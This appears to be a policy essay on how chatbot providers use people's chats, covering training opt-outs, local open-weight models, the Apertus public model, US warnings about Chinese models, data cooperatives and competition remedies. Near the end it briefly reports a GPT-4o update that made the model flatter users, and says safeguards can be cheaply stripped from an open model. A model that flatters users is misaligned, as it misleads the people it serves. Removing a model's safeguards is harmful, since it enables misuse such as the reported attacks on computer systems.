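Because so few people change the setting, a law that required providers to keep training off by default would have a large effect. European law does not clearly require this. Google relies on its "legitimate interests", not users' consent, as the legal basis for improving its models with Gemini chats, but it asks permission to use voice recordings. A spoken conversation can therefore fall under both rules, with the transcript included in training by default and the recording left out.

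Businesses already have by default the protection that such a law would give everyone else. This is odd, because businesses have lawyers to read the terms and are better able to look after themselves. Microsoft's new Copilot app suggests that a large company can build its main models without consumers' chats, and Anthropic became a leading AI company before it began using them by default.

*How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argues that people should always be able to opt out. This is a more modest demand than an opt-in rule, but it would still help users of services that offer no choice. The foundation also accepts the providers' main point, that AI tools generally become more accurate and useful as they train on more information. Microsoft's old argument about regional languages is relevant too,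 because under an opt-in rule the volunteers might resemble one another, and speakers of small languages might get a worse chatbot.

An opt-in rule could also favour the biggest company. If 6 percent of users agreed, as in the invented example, ChatGPT would still have about 72 million willing contributors a week, while a newcomer with 100,000 users would have 6,000. But large providers may not need everyone's chats, because Ouyang and colleagues improved GPT-3 with tens of thousands of prompts. A newcomer could pay people to write that many prompts.

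Opt-in therefore seems the better rule for personal chats, as long as there are limits on how often a company may ask. Without those limits, people could face repeated requests like cookie banners and press "Accept" just to dismiss them. The thumbs-up button should also require opt-in before it shares a chat, since few people would expect a quick rating to release a whole conversation they had opted out of sharing. Users still could not tell whether the company obeyed, but an inspector could check by searching the training files for chats from a sample of opted-out accounts.

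## Changing who owns and runs the service

A user who opts out of training or deletes a chat still depends on the provider to act on the request. Other remedies are meant to reduce that dependence. Some change who owns or runs the model, and others give users enough bargaining power that the provider has to negotiate with them.

### Running a model at home

Anyone with a fairly new laptop can install a free program such as Ollama or LM Studio, download an open-weight model and start typing. The main limit is the computer's memory, which has to hold the weights:

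size in GB = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, but people who run models at home usually store them at about 4 bits, which makes the models slightly less accurate. At 4 bits, 8 billion weights take about 4 GB, which fits on most laptops. Seventy billion take about 35 GB, which requires a machine that may cost a few thousand dollars. Both need some extra memory for the conversation.

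Size also affects speed, because an ordinary language model reads nearly all its weights to produce each token:

tokens per second ≈ memory speed in GB per second ÷ size in GB

A laptop that reads 100 GB a second could produce at most about 25 tokens a second with the smaller model, which is faster than most people read, and fewer than three with the larger one.

Running a model at home removes some of the secrecy. No provider keeps the chat, and users can see and change the instructions that come before their questions. The model also stays the same until they replace it, so what they have learned about its mistakes remains true. But the model's scale still makes it opaque, and setting it up takes more technical skill than opening ChatGPT.

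### How good the open models are

The best open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. Amazon's first, Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 with 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At 4 bits each, they would take up 550 GB. The download is 626 GB, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, partly because the format also stores scaling factors. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its weights for any one token, which makes it faster, but the computer still has to hold all 1.1 trillion. Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October with about a trillion weights, would need around 500 GB. For models of this size, open weights mainly give businesses a choice of who runs the model for them.

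Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other open models and with four closed ones. The table shows percentage scores on four of the tests and includes only the two current closed models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Test | Ergo | Large 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 59.1 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
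| AutomationBench-AA (agent tasks) | 70.0 | 57.8 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Amazon's private tasks | 65.4 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 3.1 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

Ergo was 15 to 20 points behind these two closed models on Amazon's private tasks and about 40 to 47 points behind on the science test. A buyer who saw only the first two rows would miss this and conclude that the best open models had caught up. Amazon kept the private tasks out of Ergo's training data, so training on them could not have raised its score, but outsiders cannot check the results. Amazon also chose which closed models to include, so the gap with the best ones may be wider.

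Most developers of open-weight models disclose little about their training data beyond the number of tokens, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) complain in *Apertus*, their technical report on a Swiss model that does disclose its data. Outsiders who have the data as well as the weights can search it for a particular newspaper's articles, or check whether it includes the questions used to test the model.

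### The warning about Chinese models

American companies that want a cheap open-weight model often choose a Chinese one. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report warning that the United States could become dependent on these models.

The companies investigated had practical reasons for choosing Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything.

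In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison only partly works, because a downloaded model keeps running even if its developer changes the terms for later versions. The committees also accept that running the model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

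The committees have a stronger case when they warn that companies can reuse a model, faults included, in different products under new names. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public found out only because an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

The committees make twelve recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026). One is for an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product much as a food label lists ingredients. The committees want it for security, and mainly for businesses to use. It would also help ordinary users, whatever they think of China, because it could name the supplier behind a "Summarise" button.

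### Apertus, a model paid for by the public

A government can also pay for a model and give it away. In *Is Another AI Possible?*, Rahman argues for public and cooperative alternatives to the big technology companies, and cites the municipal broadband network in Chattanooga, Tennessee, as evidence that public infrastructure can start small. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a free, publicly funded language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

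The Apertus team published the model's weights, the training code, scripts for rebuilding the training data and copies of the model saved during training. They used only openly available data and removed pages from any website that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the pages had been collected before the block. To keep the model from reciting its sources, they skipped some of the tokens in each text when adjusting the weights, so the model was never trained to predict every token of a passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this strongly suppressed word-for-word copying, even of texts the model had been trained on 128 times.

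Apertus and some related models used over 10 million hours of processor time on a public supercomputer, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would come to about $20 million, before salaries. Rahman cites estimates of $79 million for training GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. A rich country can afford a model like Apertus but would have to keep paying to keep up. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

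*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads by September 2026. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. These two figures are more informative than the download count, because one person or an automated system can download a model many times. The canton of Ticino is adopting Apertus to translate administrative documents, including immigration papers that it would rather not send to a commercial provider. In Basel, the news site Bajour uses a local copy to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

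The digital agency Liip tested the July 2026 update in a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. In Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), one person put the same 20 questions to versions of the chatbot running Apertus and GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its OpenAI family. Luna gave the better answer six times, Apertus twice, and they tied on 12. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time. The difference was clearer in real use, where Liip's automatic scoring rated 87 percent of Luna's answers and 59 percent of Apertus's as good, though the two versions did not receive the same questions.

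Price explains part of that gap. Apertus cost Liip about four times as much per token as Luna, so Liip gave it half as much source text. Apertus therefore had fewer documents in which to find the answer, and the test doesn't show how much of the gap is due to this and how much to the quality of the model.

Apertus also lacked the feedback that companies get from millions of users. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to its chatbot, Lumo. Users can opt in to sending the Apertus researchers anonymised feedback on the replies (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). The arrangement will show how much a developer can learn from feedback that users volunteer.

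Lumo belongs to a nonprofit, which weakens the motive to profit from people's chats, but its users still send their questions to somebody else's computers. Proton's *Lumo* says that anyone can verify the service's privacy because its code is public. This claim is too strong, because publishing code does not prove that the company's servers run only that code.

Of these remedies, full openness reduces secrecy the most. A newspaper could not tell from OpenAI's training summary whether the company had copied its articles, but with some technical help it could get a definite answer for Apertus. Openness does not help with the scale of the model or with users' lack of technical knowledge.

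### Bargaining together over data

People can also leave the model under the provider's control and bargain over the data they supply. Users would have to act together, because one person's chats are worth almost nothing to a provider.

Members of a data cooperative own the organisation that decides who may use their data and on what terms, and each member usually has one vote. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health records, lets its members choose which research projects may use theirs. In a data trust, trustees manage the data or the rights over it, and have a legal duty to act for the people who benefit. Members of a trust need not attend meetings or vote, but they have less direct control. The best-known proposal for a data trust covered data from a waterfront district in Toronto. It ended in May 2020 when Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project.

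Either body could demand audits as a condition of access and hire experts to carry them out. That would reduce secrecy without requiring members to understand the audits themselves. The body would also need staff and lawyers, and might have little money to pay them. Google's 2024 licence to use posts from the discussion site Reddit was reportedly worth $60 million a year. The money went to the company, but an equal split among Reddit's roughly 73 million daily users at the time would have given each of them 82 cents a year. Authors have done better where they hold copyright, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement came to about $3,000 a book.

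Users can also withhold data until a company changes its behaviour. In 2021 Nicholas Vincent and colleagues used the term "data leverage" for this and two related tactics: giving a company misleading data and giving useful data to its rival. Misleading data can harm users outside the dispute. Lumo users who send feedback to the Apertus team are already using the gentlest tactic, giving useful data to a rival, though they may not think of it as a protest.

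Withholding data works poorly when the data is of a common kind. Suppose a company has a million ratings of two styles of answer, and 60 percent favour one of them. By the formula used earlier for ratings, the typical error in that figure is 0.05 percentage points. If 90 percent of the raters withheld their ratings, the error would rise only to 0.15 points, and the company would hardly notice. A small group has more power if it holds most of the examples of something rare.

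Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that Rahman also discusses, had such data. In 2018 it ran a campaign in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of spoken Māori in ten days. Te Hiku built its own speech recognition from the recordings and kept control over who else could use them. But it could not control every recording of the language, and in 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser whose training data included more than 1,300 hours listed as Māori.

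Withdrawing data after publishing it is harder still. When the programming site Stack Overflow made a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or defaced their old answers. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the protesters. Chatbot users are in a slightly better position because they can switch off training on their future chats. But a strike would mean persuading millions of them to do this in the same week, and so far few have done it.

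### Moving to a rival

A user who has spent two years telling a chatbot about their diet, job and family may stay with it just to avoid starting again. European data protection law gives people a right to data portability, meaning they can receive the data they provided in a form that another service can read. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms to give users continuous access to their data. People can also use a cruder method that doesn't depend on any law, which is to ask the old chatbot to write out what it remembers about them, correct the list and paste it into a new chatbot.

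Portability places little burden on users, but the legal right covers the data a person supplied and generally not what the company inferred from it. An exported chat may also contain a friend's secrets, which the friend never agreed to share with a second company. Exporting lets users see some of what the provider holds, but the new service may be just as secretive as the old one.

Competition authorities can act on the companies directly. In September 2025 an American judge ordered Google to share search data and barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for search and its Gemini app, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. That December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google must share search data under the Digital Markets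 Act, including whether chatbot providers may receive it.

These decisions make it easier for a newcomer to reach users, and an established company may behave better if it risks losing users. The decisions do not require either company to explain itself. Users can switch to a more open provider only if they can tell which one it is, so competition would improve their understanding more if every provider had to publish the same short list of facts about how it uses chats.

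### The case for a few large providers

Large providers usually offer better models for less money, which is their clearest advantage. They can spread the cost of training over far more users than a university can. Running the model is also cheaper at scale. A home computer reads 35 GB of weights to produce one token for one person, while a data centre can read the same weights once and produce a token for each of a hundred people. Summarising an email thread with Claude Haiku 5.5 costs about $0.00035, so somebody who bought a $2,000 computer to do this instead would have to summarise about 5.7 million threads to recover the price, even with free electricity.

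Central control also allows quick repairs. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old version of GPT-4o for everybody after the update that made it flatter users. In a downloaded model, the same fault would have remained on each computer until the owner heard about it and replaced the file. Large companies also employ security teams, while home users have to protect their own computers. But a break-in at a large provider can expose millions of people's chats at once, rather than one household's.

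A customer harmed by a hosted service knows whom to complain to. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a passenger, the passenger could take the airline to a tribunal. But somebody who downloads a free model, adapts it and follows its bad advice may have nobody to sue. This is a good reason for a named company to be responsible for any service that gives medical or legal advice, but that company could just as well run an open model.

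Dangerous uses are a stronger argument for keeping some models closed. A provider that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts and add safeguards later, but it cannot recall weights once people have copied them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model of the Chinese company Zhipu with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer had reported that this model could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its makers had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used an open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

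The committee's chairs want America to build more open-weight models of its own, so even they do not treat the danger as a reason to keep every model closed. Their evidence concerns the most capable models and has little bearing on one that translates documents in Ticino, so a sensible rule would restrict the release of weights according to what the model can do. Such a rule would limit public understanding, because outsiders could not download the models they most need to examine.

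### Whether anyone looks inside

Hardly any users could learn anything from a model's weights. The claim that openness lets the public understand AI, which supporters of open models often make, is therefore wrong if taken literally.

The better argument is that independent experts can inspect models for everyone else, as they do with medicines. Some evidence suggests they will. Outsiders showed that part of DeepSeek-R1's political censorship was in its weights, which users of the official app could not have discovered. AI Singapore, which adapts models for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that it chose Apertus partly because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. Samuel Hufschmid, an editor at Bajour, gave a similar reason for using it in a newsroom: "With Apertus, we know what we're building on."

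But publishing a model does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. Medicines regulators have staff, budgets and a duty to check each new drug, while an open model may get only the attention that volunteers and university researchers can spare. A government could set aside part of a public model's computing budget for outside audits. Two percent of the 10 million hours would give auditors 200,000 hours, enough for many experiments but far too little to retrain the largest model.

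Experts also need access to more than the model. When Liip asked how many people live in Zurich, Apertus gave a fairly recent number with the wrong date. Because Liip runs the chatbot, it could read the search logs, which showed that the search program had ranked statistical documents from 2010 to 2013 above the current pages. The older documents had then filled the limited space for sources. An expert with only the published weights could not have seen this ranking.
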